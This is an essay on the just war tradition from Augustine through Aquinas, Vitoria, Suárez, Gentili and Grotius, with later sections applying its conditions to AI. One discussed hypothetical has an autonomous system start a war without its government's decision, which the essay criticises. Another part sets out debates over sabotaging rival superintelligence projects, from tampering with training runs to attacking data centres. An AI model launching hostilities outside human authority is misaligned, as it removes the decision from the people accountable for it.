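# The classical just war tradition from Augustine to Grotius and its use in debates about AI

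## The authors, their texts and the modern list of conditions

The just war tradition is a line of Christian and natural-law writing on when it is right to go to war. It runs from Augustine (354–430), bishop of Hippo in Roman North Africa, to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius (1583–1645). Writers in the tradition hold that war can be right, but only under stated moral conditions. Pacifists, by contrast, hold that war is never right. Realists, as political theorists call them, hold that moral rules do not apply to war, so a state may fight whenever fighting serves its interests. Churches, philosophers and armies still use the just war conditions. Writers on AI have applied them to autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action), to AI systems that advise governments on going to war, and to attacks on other states' AI projects.

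Modern writers divide the subject in two. *Jus ad bellum* means the conditions for going to war, and *jus in bello* means the rules for conduct once a war has begun. The second set binds everyone who fights, whoever was right to start: the law on conduct, as the ICRC's *Jus ad bellum and jus in bello* explains, is independent of the reasons for the war. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross.) The usual modern list for going to war has six conditions:

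- Right authority: only someone with no superior to appeal to, normally a sovereign, may start a war.
- Just cause: the side attacked has done, or is doing, a wrong that warrants force.
- Right intention: those who fight aim at good, above all a just peace, and not at cruelty or gain.
- Last resort: the ruler has tried reasonable peaceful means, or has none available.
- Probability of success: the war has a reasonable prospect of achieving its just aim.
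- Proportionality: the war as a whole does not cause more harm than the wrong it answers.

The Latin headings "jus ad bellum" and "jus in bello" date from the twentieth century. Robert Kolb, in *Origin of the twin terms jus ad bellum/jus in bello* (1997), traced both to the years of the League of Nations. Enriques used "jus ad bellum" in 1928, apparently coining it. The jurist Josef Kunz used the pair in a 1934 article, but lawyers adopted it widely only after the Second World War. Grotius had come close to the distinction in 1625, when he wrote of a law among nations that holds both for going to war and in war. Immanuel Kant later drew it explicitly, in German.

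Kolb attributes the long delay to the weight that older authors put on cause. In their doctrine, a side without a just cause had no rights in war, which left little room for a separate code binding both sides equally. They did write about conduct. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, asked whether armies may use ambushes, and answered that they may hide their plans but may not lie to an enemy or break a promise. But he treated this as a question about what a just war permits, not as part of a separate body of law.

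### Augustine on war and peace

Augustine never wrote a treatise on war. His views are scattered across letters, sermons, biblical commentary and polemics against rival sects, written over several decades for other purposes. The most useful text is *Letter 189*, written in 418 to Boniface, a Roman commander in Africa who had asked for spiritual guidance. Augustine first assured him that a soldier can please God. He cited King David, who was a soldier, and John the Baptist, who told soldiers to be content with their pay but did not tell them to leave the army. "Peace should be the object of your desire," he wrote, and war should be waged only out of necessity. Boniface was to keep faith even with the enemy, show mercy to captives, and kill out of necessity, not by his own will.

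Augustine knew that requiring war to aim at peace excludes almost nobody if it is the only test. In *The City of God*, he observed that everyone who makes war wants peace. Those who break a peace want a different one that suits them better, and even robbers keep the peace with their comrades so that they can rob other people more safely. Augustine therefore distinguished between kinds of peace, and thought that the peace of unjust men does not deserve the name when compared with the peace of the just.

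In his bleakest passage on the subject, in the same book, Augustine answers the claim that the wise man will wage just wars. He says the wise man will "lament the necessity of just wars", since only the wrongdoing of the other side compels him to fight them. Anyone who can think about such wars without pain is in a worse state still, because he has "lost human feeling". On this view, a just war is a grim duty rather than an achievement for a good ruler in a damaged world.

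Two further passages did the most to shape the later conditions. In *Against Faustus*, a polemic against a Manichaean teacher, Augustine wrote that much depends on the causes for which men undertake wars and on their authority for doing so, and he assigned the power to make war to the monarch. In his questions on the first books of the Bible, he noted that people normally define just wars as those that avenge injuries. "Injury" (*iniuria*) in these Latin texts means any violation of right, not only physical harm. The word "normally" indicates that Augustine was repeating a definition already in circulation. *Augustine on War*, in First Things, points out that several of his remarks on war were truisms that went back to Cicero and other Roman writers.

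### How his remarks became a doctrine

Nobody assembled these passages into a doctrine for some seven centuries after Augustine's death, and the text that soldiers and churchmen knew best under his name was a forgery. *Gravi de pugna* ("of a hard battle") is a short fifth-century letter, also supposedly written to the general Boniface. The forger tells Boniface not to doubt the outcome, because God watches the battle and gives victory to the just side. This implies that winning proves a war was just. Augustine rejected that idea, and his real letter to Boniface contains nothing like it. Bernard of Clairvaux nevertheless invoked the forgery, crusaders heard it read out at the siege of Lisbon in 1147, and it passed as genuine until Erasmus rejected it in the sixteenth century.

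The genuine passages came back into use through Gratian, a teacher of church law whose *Decretum* (c. 1140) collected centuries of conflicting authorities and tried to reconcile them. Its *causa* 23 starts from an invented case, in which orthodox bishops lead a defence against attacking heretics, and asks what makes a war just. According to Winroth's *Just War and Crusades* (2022), Gratian was the first to give the concept sustained reflection. He concluded that war is not in itself a sin, but that cruelty, the desire to harm and the lust for domination are. Phillip Wynn, in *The Modern Construction of an Augustinian Just War* (2013), counts at least 78 quotations from Augustine in that *causa*. Pope Gregory the Great is second, with thirteen.

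Historians disagree about whether there was a theory for Gratian to recover. The belief that Augustine founded the Christian doctrine of just war is only about a century old, as Wynn shows. Its chief promoter was Alfred Vanderpol, a French civil engineer and Catholic peace campaigner, who argued from 1911 onwards that a single doctrine had passed from Augustine to Aquinas and through to the end of the sixteenth century. He reasoned that because every text Aquinas used is in the *Decretum*, and nothing in the *Decretum* contradicts Augustine, the doctrines of Augustine, the church lawyers and Aquinas must be the same. This inference is weak, because a compiler can take a sentence out of context and use it for a quite different purpose without changing its wording.

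Frederick Russell, whose *The Just War in the Middle Ages* (1975) became a standard history, still began the tradition with Augustine but read him more closely. In Russell's reading, Augustine saw a just war fought without hatred as an act of love that stops evildoers from sinning further. Augustine also did not separate crime from sin, so war could punish both, which opened the way to war against heretics. But Russell also found that Augustine's formula for the just war disappeared from view soon after his death and returned in full only with Gratian.

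David Lenihan drew a harsher conclusion in *The Origins and Early Development of the Notion of the Just War* (1995). He found only a few scattered references to just war in Augustine's surviving works, which fill twelve large volumes of the standard nineteenth-century edition and give far more attention to grace and original sin. The references also conflict. Augustine says in one place that a righteous soldier may obey an unjust ruler's orders, but hints elsewhere that he may not. The wars in question were mostly police actions inside a collapsing empire. When Attila the Hun marched on Rome in 452, a generation after Augustine's death, Pope Leo I went out to negotiate and never appealed to a doctrine of just war, which is odd if such a doctrine was in general use. Lenihan placed Augustine close to the older Christian pacifists. The philosopher Robert Holmes saw much the same inconsistency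 but drew the opposite conclusion, that Augustine accepted war and put only very weak restraints on starting one.

Wynn went furthest and denied that Augustine originated a Christian idea of just war. Augustine declined to enter on "the long discussion of just and unjust wars" in *Against Faustus*, exactly where a theory would belong, and no such discussion exists elsewhere in his works, which is hard to explain if he had a theory. John Mark Mattox (2006) argued instead that Augustine's remarks rest on consistent premises and so reveal a theory that he never stated, though Mattox conceded that none of Augustine's 116 surviving works is about just war.

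The historian Robert Markus argued in 1983 that Augustine changed his mind about war, which poses a problem for Mattox's position. According to Markus, Augustine accepted the empire's wars rather easily when he wrote *Against Faustus* in the late 390s, a time when many Christians saw the empire's conversion as the fulfilment of prophecy. By the time of *The City of God* he had lost that confidence and saw just war as a regrettable necessity. If Markus is right, a single theory drawn from both books mixes two stages of Augustine's thinking. The evidence favours the view that the compilers built most of the theory, although they had some of Augustine's ideas to work from. Even Lenihan grants that Augustine allowed wars under lawful authority for defence or redress. But Augustine never supplied a set of conditions, all of which a ruler must meet before starting a war.

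### From Aquinas to Grotius

Aquinas listed three conditions for a just war around 1270: the authority of a ruler, a just cause and a right intention. The list appears in *War*, question 40 of the second half of the second part of his *Summa Theologiae*, where he addressed whether a Christian may fight at all, given such texts as Christ's warning that those who take up the sword will perish by it. He supported each condition with a quotation from Augustine, and the quotations show how much he relied on collections like Gratian's *Decretum*. One quotation, on the peaceful wars of God's true worshippers, is in the *Decretum* but in no known work of Augustine.

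Francisco de Vitoria (d. 1546), a Dominican theologian at Salamanca, lectured on the law of war in 1539, after Spain had conquered Mexico and Peru. He asked whether Spain had any right to make war on peoples who had done it no wrong and had never been subject to its king. His work therefore centred on just cause, and he denied that religious difference or expanding an empire was one.

Francisco Suárez (1548–1617), a Jesuit who taught at Coimbra, wrote a disputation, *On War*, that was published in 1621. By then sovereign states recognised no common judge above them, and a prince who fought over a wrong acted as accuser, judge and executioner in his own case. Suárez asked what such a prince must establish before going to war, including how likely he must be to win.

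Grotius published *On the Law of War and Peace* in 1625, while in exile in Paris during the Thirty Years' War. Catholic and Protestant powers no longer accepted the same religious authorities, so he looked for a law that would bind them all, drawing on natural law, Roman law and ancient history as well as on theologians. He often cited Augustine, but Wynn notes that neither Grotius nor the other writers named Augustine as the inventor of just war doctrine.

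### The making of the modern list

None of these authors gives the six conditions as a list. The table shows where each condition appears. "In passing" marks an idea the author raises without making it a condition.

| | Right authority | Just cause | Right intention | Last resort | Probability of success | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustine (scattered remarks) | yes | yes | yes | in passing | no | no |
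| Aquinas (c. 1270) | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Vitoria (1539) | yes | yes | in passing | in passing | no | yes |
| Suárez (1621) | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Grotius (1625) | yes, for public war | yes | in passing | as advice | as advice | as advice |
| US bishops (1983) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Catechism (1992) | in passing | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

Suárez comes nearest to the modern list, but his formal list has only three conditions: lawful power, just cause and a proper manner of waging war. The third replaces Aquinas's condition of right intention. Suárez covers prior demands for redress, the chances of victory and the losses a war will bring at various points in his detailed discussion. Grotius put most of his remarks on such matters in a chapter that warns against rushing into war even with a just cause, so they are advice to a ruler who already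 has the right to fight.

Twentieth-century churchmen and scholars gathered these pieces into a single list. The US Catholic bishops' 1983 pastoral letter on nuclear weapons, *The Challenge of Peace*, listed all six conditions and added a seventh, "comparative justice", which requires that the rights at stake on one side outweigh those on the other enough to justify killing. The bishops drew directly on historical scholarship, and Wynn points out that their note on surveys of the tradition lists Russell's book first.

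The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* (1992) has a different and shorter list. Paragraph 2309 permits military defence on four conditions: the aggressor's damage must be lasting, grave and certain; other means must have proved impractical or ineffective; there must be serious prospects of success; and the use of arms must not produce graver evils than the one it removes. Right intention is missing, and all that remains of right authority is that the judgement belongs to those responsible for the common good. Just cause has also changed. Aquinas required that the people attacked deserve it for some fault, so his condition could cover a war of punishment, while paragraph 2309 is about defence against an aggressor. The Catechism calls its four conditions the "traditional elements" of just war doctrine, although three of them are absent from Aquinas's question on war.

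## Right authority and right intention

Aquinas put authority first among his three conditions for a just war. He argued that a private person may not start a war over a wrong done to him, because he can take his claim to the court of his superior. Nor may he call the people together to fight, which any war requires. Rulers, however, have charge of the community. They already use the sword against criminals inside it, as Paul's Letter to the Romans allows, and Aquinas concluded that they may also use it against enemies outside.

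Aquinas's argument requires that a sovereign have no court to go to, but he never says so, and readers have to infer it from his remark about private people. Vitoria says it explicitly in *On the Indians, or on the Law of War*, where he writes that princes are judges in their own cases because they have no superior (§29).

In New Advent's translation, *Question 40. War*, Aquinas ends his argument about authority by quoting Augustine's statement that the natural order of peace gives the power to declare war to those who hold supreme authority. The statement is from *Against Faustus*, book 22, chapter 75, where Augustine was defending the wars of Moses. Augustine argued that a good man under an ungodly king may fight without guilt even if the king's order is wrong, because his position makes obedience a duty. A man who fights at the command of God, who never orders anything wrong, must then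 be even more blameless. Augustine uses the ruler's power to make war only as a step in this defence. He says that the monarch may go to war "if he thinks it advisable", but does not say in this chapter what the monarch must establish first.

### Limits on the ruler's judgement

Vitoria gave rulers much less discretion, and he began by narrowing who may start a war. Only a "perfect" community may do so, meaning one that is complete in itself, with its own laws, council and magistrates (§7). Castile and Venice are examples. The Duke of Alba's lands are part of Castile, so he cannot start a war unless ancient custom or necessity gives him the right (§9).

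Vitoria held that even a true sovereign's belief in his cause is not always enough to make a war just, because he may be making an error he could have avoided (§20). Princes also "nearly always think theirs is a just cause", so if belief were enough, very many wars would be just on both sides. Everyone fighting would then be innocent, and nobody could lawfully kill anybody. Vitoria therefore required an exceedingly careful examination of the causes of the war, in which the prince listens to those who oppose it on grounds of fairness (§21). Because a king cannot do this alone, the decision should rest on the judgement of many wise and upright people, and councillors who neglect to examine the case share the blame for an unjust war (§24).

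Subjects have duties too, though lighter ones. Anyone convinced that a war is unjust must not serve in it, even if the prince commands him, because nobody can authorise the killing of innocent people (§22). This holds even if his belief is mistaken (§23). But people with no seat in the council need not investigate whether a war is just, because they could not stop it and a state cannot explain all its acts to everyone (§25). The exception is a war so plainly unjust that ignorance is no excuse. Vitoria's example is the soldiers who crucified Christ on Pilate's order (§26).

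Vitoria held that a subject who doubts whether a war is just may still fight in it. The theologian Adrian had taught the opposite, but Vitoria replied that if every doubter stayed at home, the country might fall to its enemies, which he considered worse than fighting with a doubt (§31). He compared the soldier to the Roman officer who carried out a judge's sentence without being sure that it was right, and he cited Augustine's passage on the ungodly king. In practice, then, Vitoria relied on the council to prevent unjust wars and on ordinary soldiers to prevent only the most blatant ones.

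This leaves the sovereign as judge in his own case, which no court would allow a private litigant to be. Suárez, whom Daniel Schwartz calls by far the most systematic of the leading scholastic writers on war, treated the matter as one of jurisdiction. In the central passage, quoted in *Francisco Suárez, Theory of War* (Faraco 2025), he argues that a supreme prince can take vengeance on another prince or state just as he can punish his own subjects when they harm others, because the offence makes the offender subject to him. Private vengeance, by contrast, is wrong in itself, and if the law allowed it, people would use it as an excuse for riots and wars. Suárez concluded that whoever makes war without authority acts against justice, and not only against charity, even if his cause is good.

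This explains why somebody must hold the power to punish wrongs between states, but it does not make the prince impartial. If he is mistaken about the offence, he has no jurisdiction over the other side, and no higher court can correct him. Vitoria drew a practical restraint from this problem. A prince who acts as judge must follow the rules that bind judges, and no judge would evict someone from a property while the title was in doubt. So the Emperor may not drive the King of France out of Burgundy while its ownership is uncertain (§27). The King must examine his own title and listen calmly to the other side (§29).

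### Private war and delegated war

Aquinas had denied private people the right to make war because they have a court to go to. Grotius argued that they regain the right to use force where there is no court. In book I, chapter 3 of his treatise, which Project Gutenberg has in an abridged translation, he calls a war public if the holder of sovereign power wages it and private if people fight without authority from the state. He agreed that courts had greatly reduced the right of private people to use force, since a disinterested judge is better for peace than an angry victim. But he held that a law against taking justice into one's own hands applies only where a legal remedy exists. The remedy may be missing for a moment, as when a robber attacks at night and the victim cannot wait for a magistrate, or missing altogether, as at sea, in a desert, on an uninhabited island, or where a judge openly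 refuses to hear the case (§2).

The scholastics disagreed about how far that right extends when a superior exists but does nothing. Vitoria let anyone defend himself and his property by force (§3), but only at the moment of danger (§5). He added that if a king fails to punish an attack by one city or duke on another, the victims may begin a war themselves, and even a private person may strike first if he has no other way to be safe (§9). Grotius noted that others rejected Vitoria's view. Suárez allowed private people only just defence, but held that if a prince neglects to avenge and defend the community, the whole community may avenge itself and take that authority away from him.

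Grotius also asked when an official below the sovereign may start a war. He allowed officials to put down small disturbances, and to act without consulting anyone if the danger leaves no time. If the sovereign has given them power in advance to respond to an attack, he held, the war counts as the sovereign's own. But they may not go to war on a guess about what the sovereign would want, because letting subordinates make war at their discretion would endanger the state (§5). Grotius applied this to the Roman commander Manlius, who attacked the Galatians. They had supplied troops to Rome's enemy Antiochus, but Rome had since made peace with him, and Grotius held that the Roman people should decide how to punish the Galatians.

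### Hostilities begun by autonomous weapons

Most writing on autonomous weapons deals with how they would behave in a war that people have already started. In *The Automation of Authority*, Phillips (2021) asks whether such a weapon could justly start one. In his example, a government deploys a system in peacetime that monitors armed groups around the world. The system finds credible evidence of an imminent attack, concludes that diplomacy cannot prevent it, and strikes. It may tell the armed forces what it is doing, but they have no time to respond. To make the case as favourable as he can, Phillips assumes that the threat is real and that the system keeps civilian casualties to a minimum. He concludes that the war still fails the condition of right authority, because the government took no part in the decision to go to war and the will of the state was therefore absent.

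An obvious reply is that the state authorised the system by deploying it. International law already gives some support for holding states responsible for bodies that act in their name. Phillips answers that defenders of these weapons want something different. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, for instance, has described robots as potentially perfect enforcers of law, and a war they fought would serve justice rather than the political will of a nation. This answer is weak, because a government can decide, as an act of political will, to set up an impartial enforcer, as it does when it appoints judges.

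Phillips also considers dropping the condition. Perhaps it does not matter who starts a war that meets all the other conditions, as Cécile Fabre argued in 2008 without reference to machines. Phillips adds that a competent machine would hardly have begun the Iraq War. In reply, he cites Yitzhak Benbaji, who holds that a people should be able to veto a war fought in its name. The people a war is meant to help should also have a veto, since they can best judge whether the help is worth having. Phillips's example is the Kuwaitis in the Gulf War. These vetoes make unjust wars less likely, and nobody can use them against a system that acts alone. This is a better argument, but it depends on the weapon's design and is much weaker if the government can stop the system before it strikes. Phillips does not call for a ban, and he leaves open whether the law should change to accommodate such weapons.

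He does not draw on the older authors, but Grotius's rules on delegation would divide his example into two cases. If the government had ordered the system in advance to answer a defined kind of attack, the war would begin on the sovereign's authority. If the system had only a general instruction to protect the country, and inferred that the government would want a strike, it would be closer to Manlius's position. Vitoria's rules are harder to satisfy in either case, because he wanted many people to examine the cause and hear the arguments against it, and a system built for speed leaves no time for that.

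Requiring a human to approve each attack may not solve the problem. *AI in War and by the Military*, a literature review, cites Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who warn that people overloaded with data will accept a machine's recommendations one after another without real thought. A head of government who approved a war this way would hold the right office but would not have made the examination Vitoria demanded.

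Pope Leo XIV took a stricter line in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), which also declares just war theory outdated. Aleteia's *The Pope says “just war theory” is over* quotes paragraph 198, where Leo writes that it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. The rule covers every decision to kill, both at the start of a war and during it, so it would exclude Phillips's system even if a parliament had authorised it in advance. Leo objects that AI brings conflict about more quickly, makes it more impersonal and lowers the threshold for violence. Paragraph 200 requires "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" over lethal decisions, and automatic approval would not meet that standard. Leo also rejects the hope behind MacIntosh's proposal, writing that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable.

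### Bad motives in a just war

Aquinas's third condition is that those who fight must intend to promote good or avoid evil. He says a lawful ruler with a just cause can still wage an unlawful war if the intention is wicked. He cites chapter 74 of the same book of *Against Faustus*, where Augustine says the real evils of war are the love of violence, vengeful cruelty, implacable hatred, wild resistance and the lust for power. Augustine calls it mere cowardice to object to the death of people who will soon die anyway.

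Augustine goes on to say that good men generally go to war to punish these vices, so he has the enemy's vices at least partly in mind. Aquinas applied the list to the side with the just cause and concluded that such passions can make its war unlawful. This extension is fair, since Augustine praised Moses for fighting out of obedience and not ferocity. But Augustine does not say in this passage that a bad motive makes an otherwise just war unlawful.

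It is also unclear whose intention counts. The modern translation *Question 40 War* gives the Latin phrase as *intentio bellantium*, the intention of those who are waging war. If that includes every soldier, hardly any war has been lawful, because every large army includes some cruel men. The condition is easier to apply if the phrase means the ruler. That reading fits Aquinas's remark elsewhere in the question that a private person who fights on a ruler's authority uses a sword that someone else has commissioned him to use.

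Grotius thought bad motives blameworthy but denied that they make a war unjust or invalidate its conquests (II.22 §17). A state with a good claim may fight mainly for another reason, such as honour or advantage, and a war that began as the pursuit of a right may turn into a war for power. If a king recovers a stolen province but fights chiefly for glory, Aquinas would judge the war unlawful, while Grotius would blame the king but consider the war just and the province his.

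Aquinas and Grotius were answering different questions. Aquinas asked whether it is always a sin to wage war, and a bad motive can turn a permitted act into a sin. Grotius was setting out the rights of states, and needed to know who owns what when the fighting stops. The advantage of his rule is that a defeated state cannot reopen a settlement by questioning the victor's motives. The disadvantage is that motives help to predict conduct, since a king who fights for glory is less likely to stop once he has the province back.

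### Whether a machine needs a right intention

Biggar (2023), in *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the intention of the human soldier. Just warriors, in his account, aim to stop a particular outbreak of grave wrongdoing and to reach a just peace, not to annihilate the enemy, so they need self-restraint and mercy. Biggar does not think remote-controlled drones destroy these virtues. Robert Sparrow had argued that pilots who never meet their enemies can feel only an abstract compassion for them, which rules out genuine mercy. Biggar replies that a drone's cameras can bring the pilot face to face with the target, and that a pilot who is out of danger has more room for caution than a soldier under fire.

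Biggar is more worried about weapons that decide to strike on their own. A good officer can follow the purpose of a rule when its wording no longer fits the situation. At the Battle of Cape St Vincent in 1797, Nelson disobeyed his admiral's orders but served their aim, and the admiral later defended him. Biggar argues that machines cannot do this and would struggle, for example, to recognise a genuine attempt to surrender. He relies on Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, which described the systems of its time. AI models have since become far better at interpreting context, so this part of the argument needs newer evidence.

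Biggar's conclusion about responsibility does not depend on it. He holds that the people who launch an autonomous weapon are responsible for what it does. Biggar allows that a threat may be grave enough to justify launching one, but only if those people have honestly considered the worst that could happen and judged that they could bear it. If they could not bear it, he thinks they must do without the weapon, even if that means losing the war.

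Biggar does not ask whether the machine itself needs a right intention. The older texts, again used as an illustration, suggest that it does not, as long as the people who send it have one. In Grotius's view, a cruel motive does not make a war unjust, so the absence of any motive cannot do so either. Aquinas's condition gives the same result if it applies to the ruler, because the weapon is then only an instrument. A machine without passions would have none of the vices on Augustine's list, but Aquinas also required an aim at some good, which a human would have to supply.

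Biggar says that an intention not to harm civilians is real only if people act on it by earnestly trying to avoid the harm. By this test, a commander who releases a weapon that he knows cannot recognise surrender does not have a right intention, even if he believes he does.

Phillips's example is harder to fit. When his system opens fire, nobody in the government has formed an intention about this particular enemy. The government did intend to protect its people when it deployed the system, but it could hardly have aimed at a just peace with opponents it had not yet identified. On Aquinas's terms, the war is therefore doubtful on intention as well as authority.

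## Just cause and the fear of future harm

Aquinas's second condition is a just cause. He based it on a sentence from Augustine's note on the Book of Joshua (*Questions on the Heptateuch* 6.10), which he quotes in *Summa Theologiae*. Augustine wrote that people normally define just wars as those that avenge injuries, and that a state deserves war if it has refused to make amends for wrongs its people have done or to return what it took unjustly. In both cases the wrong is in the past and the state has had a chance to put it right. The definition does not mention possible future harm.

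Aquinas concluded that those attacked must deserve it "on account of some fault". But a ruler can violate another's rights through an honest mistake, which is an injury without a fault. Vitoria held that such a ruler commits no sin by fighting if he could not have known better, but that the other side's war is still the just one (§32). This is hard to reconcile with Vitoria's own statement that there can be no vengeance without a preceding fault (§13). The same problem arises with AI, because a government may endanger other countries while sincerely believing that its project is safe.

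### Vitoria's single cause

Vitoria recognised only one just cause for starting a war, "a wrong received" (§13). He argued that a prince may not use the sword against his own subjects unless they have done wrong. Since he has no greater authority over foreigners, he may not attack foreigners who have done no harm either. The rule does not apply to repelling an attack.

Three common reasons for war fail this test. Difference of religion is not a just cause, and Vitoria had argued in his previous lecture that the Indians' refusal to accept Christianity gave Spain no right to their lands (§10). Enlarging an empire is not a just cause, because both sides could then have an equally just cause (§11). Vitoria used the same argument to show that a prince's belief in his cause is not enough to make a war just. A prince's glory or profit is not a just cause, because he holds his authority from the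 state and must use it for the common good (§12). Vitoria added that a prince who makes his subjects fight and pay for his private gain treats them as slaves.

Even a real wrong may be too small to justify war (§14). A state does not punish every offence at home with death, exile or confiscation. War brings slaughter, fire and devastation, so a prince may not wage it over slight wrongs.

Vitoria allowed force to protect innocent people outside the prince's own state. In his previous lecture, he accepted that the Spaniards could rightly use force to stop human sacrifice. In the lecture on war, he argued that the whole world gives princes authority to prevent foreigners from committing wrongs, because society could not hold together if nobody could restrain people who harm the innocent (§19).

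Vitoria lets a prince act on fear of an enemy only after the enemy has done wrong. A prince fighting a just war may then pull down fortresses and take hostages, ships and arms if this is necessary to prevent another attack (§18). Vitoria compares him to a magistrate, who can make a man who has wronged a neighbour give a bond or leave the city if the neighbour still fears him. Vitoria comes closest to allowing preventive war when he counts attempted wrongs as well as completed ones (§1).

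### Gentili and Grotius on fear

Alberico Gentili (1552–1608), an Italian Protestant who taught Roman law at Oxford, thought it foolish to wait to be wronged before going to war. His *De iure belli* (1598) has a chapter on expedient defence, by which he meant war "through fear that we may ourselves be attacked" (I.14). Panizza (2005), in *Political Theory and Jurisprudence in Gentili's De Iure Belli*, contrasts this idea with Vitoria's rule and traces it to Renaissance humanists, who drew political lessons from Cicero, Thucydides and other ancient writers.

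Gentili denied that any general rule can settle what a state may reasonably fear. Some Roman lawyers had required an actual and evident danger, but he thought private law definitions unsuitable for great public questions. He quoted Cicero's view that everyone should be free to fear what he chooses. Since that would excuse almost any war, he turned to power, which other states can observe. He argued that powerful and ambitious princes are never content and end up attacking everyone, so other states should stop them before they grow too strong. He had in mind the Turks and the Spaniards, whom he accused of plotting universal dominion. "Shall we wait until actually they take up arms?" he asked. He wanted a balance of power like the one Lorenzo de' Medici had kept in Italy.

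Gentili's phrase for a good reason to fear is *probabilis timendi causa*. *Probabilis* means plausible or defensible (the standard English translation has "justifiable"), so the danger did not have to be more likely than not. He could accept this low standard partly because he thought a war could be just on both sides. He wrote that human beings see justice only dimly and that two honest litigants can each have a plausible case, so the loser is not guilty of injustice. Vitoria, by contrast, treated a war that is truly just on both sides as a contradiction.

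Grotius rejected expedient defence in *Defense of Person and Property* (II.1 §17), where a marginal note identifies Gentili as his target. He held that a neighbour's growing power may be a reason of policy for fighting a war that is just on other grounds, but cannot make the war just. In the translation Panizza quotes, Grotius calls it "abhorrent to every principle of equity" that the possibility of being attacked should give a right to attack. He argued that nobody ever has complete security, and that people must rely on divine providence and harmless precautions against uncertain fears.

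Grotius took this standard from his rules for private people (§5). A man may strike first if an assailant seizes a weapon with an apparent intention to kill him. He may not kill someone who is only plotting to poison him, because knowing about the plot gives him time to prevent it in other ways. Grotius quotes the Roman writer Aulus Gellius, who said that a gladiator must kill or be killed, but that ordinary life does not impose this choice.

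In *On the Unjust Causes of War*, Grotius wrote that a state may strike first only if it has moral certainty, or as much certainty as human affairs allow, about its neighbour's power and intention (II.22 §5, printed under §4 in the abridged translation). In the wording of Liberty Fund's *Hugo Grotius discusses the just causes of going to war*, the neighbour must have "a full Intention to injure us". A new fortress across the border is not a just cause unless a treaty forbids it, because the worried state can build a fortress of its own.

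Grotius was less strict when he defined just cause in general. He read Augustine's word "avenge" to include preventing injuries as well as punishing them (II.1 §2). The reading is doubtful, since both of Augustine's examples are wrongs that a state has already done and refused to repair. But it allowed Grotius to treat a threatened injury as a just cause if the threat was certain enough.

His demand for certainty has since been challenged. *On the Importance of a Drawn Sword* (Clough and Stiltner, 2007) reports that the challenge in debates about Iraq and Iran came from people who wanted a more permissive category of preventive war.

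### Punishing crimes abroad

Grotius allowed a sovereign to forestall distant violence only indirectly, by punishing a wrong that someone has begun but not completed (II.1 §16). This limit is clear in the fuller version that Panizza quotes, but the abridged translation makes the passage sound like a general right to prevent remote aggression. In his chapter on punishment, Grotius cites the Romans' view that they could justly declare war on King Perseus of Macedon unless he proved that his military preparations were not aimed at them (II.20 §39). But he held that an intended wrong warrants war only if the plan is atrocious and threatens the gravest consequences.

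Grotius also let sovereigns punish grave breaches of natural law that do not affect them, such as crimes against other states or their subjects (II.20 §40). Vitoria and several later scholastics had held that a prince may punish only those who have injured his own state or over whom he has jurisdiction. Grotius replied that the right to punish comes from nature and not from government. Individuals had it before states existed, and it then passed to sovereigns.

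Allowing wars of punishment goes further than Vitoria's defence of the innocent, which aims to rescue victims and gives no reason to continue fighting once they are safe. It also gives any strong state an excuse to sit in judgement on others. Grotius saw this danger, warned against mistaking the customs of some nations for the law of nature, and wrote that wars of punishment are suspect unless the crimes are manifest and enormous (II.20 §§41–43).

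### Sabotage of superintelligence projects

The dispute over fear has reappeared in arguments about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state whose rival is close to superintelligence will see its survival at risk whatever happens, because the rival could either keep control of the system and dominate every other state or lose control of it and endanger everyone.

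Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to respond with preventive sabotage, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could escalate from spying and covert tampering with training runs to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres, though Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

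Much of this is a prediction about how states will behave, and a state's fear can explain an attack without justifying it. Grotius drew the same distinction when discussing the Peloponnesian War. Following Thucydides, he wrote that its real cause was Sparta's jealousy of the growing power of Athens, while the quarrels of smaller states were the pretext (II.22 §1). Hendrycks and colleagues also cite Thucydides, but to describe how a rising power alarms its rivals.

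Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues raised a moral objection to the threat of sabotage, calling it "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. In their view, the coercive act is the bid for total dominance, which other states can consider an act of war. They add that no state could trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully, and that such a promise from the United States would not reassure Russia. Hendrycks and Khoja cite no just war author and argue mainly from deterrence theory, but their reasoning is close to Gentili's argument about Spain. Grotius's objection also applies to it, because a state can distrust a rival's promises without knowing what the rival intends.

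They think a rival's belligerent intention is clear if it hardens its project against attack and rejects transparency and negotiation, even after repeated escalation. By Grotius's principles, the hardening is weak evidence, since he held that any state may fortify its own territory. A government might also bury its data centres because other governments have threatened to bomb them. Refusing inspections is better evidence, at least if the state demanding them would accept them too.

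Other critics doubt that a state could know enough to act. Rehman and his colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, and Jason Ross Arnold notes that a rival's progress is hard to observe. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether any state could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state whose AI systems did AI research without human help could get far ahead in those months. They also argue that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, and that their proposed inspections would reduce it. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a policy, but a state considering a particular strike would still lack the knowledge that Grotius required.

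Burdette and Demelash studied the risk of preventive attacks over advanced AI and found preventive war unlikely in absolute terms.

### The draft treaty's Protective Actions

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a ban instead. Abecassis had earlier argued that sabotage would not hurt a determined rival enough to deter it. The draft treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, prohibit large training runs and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence.

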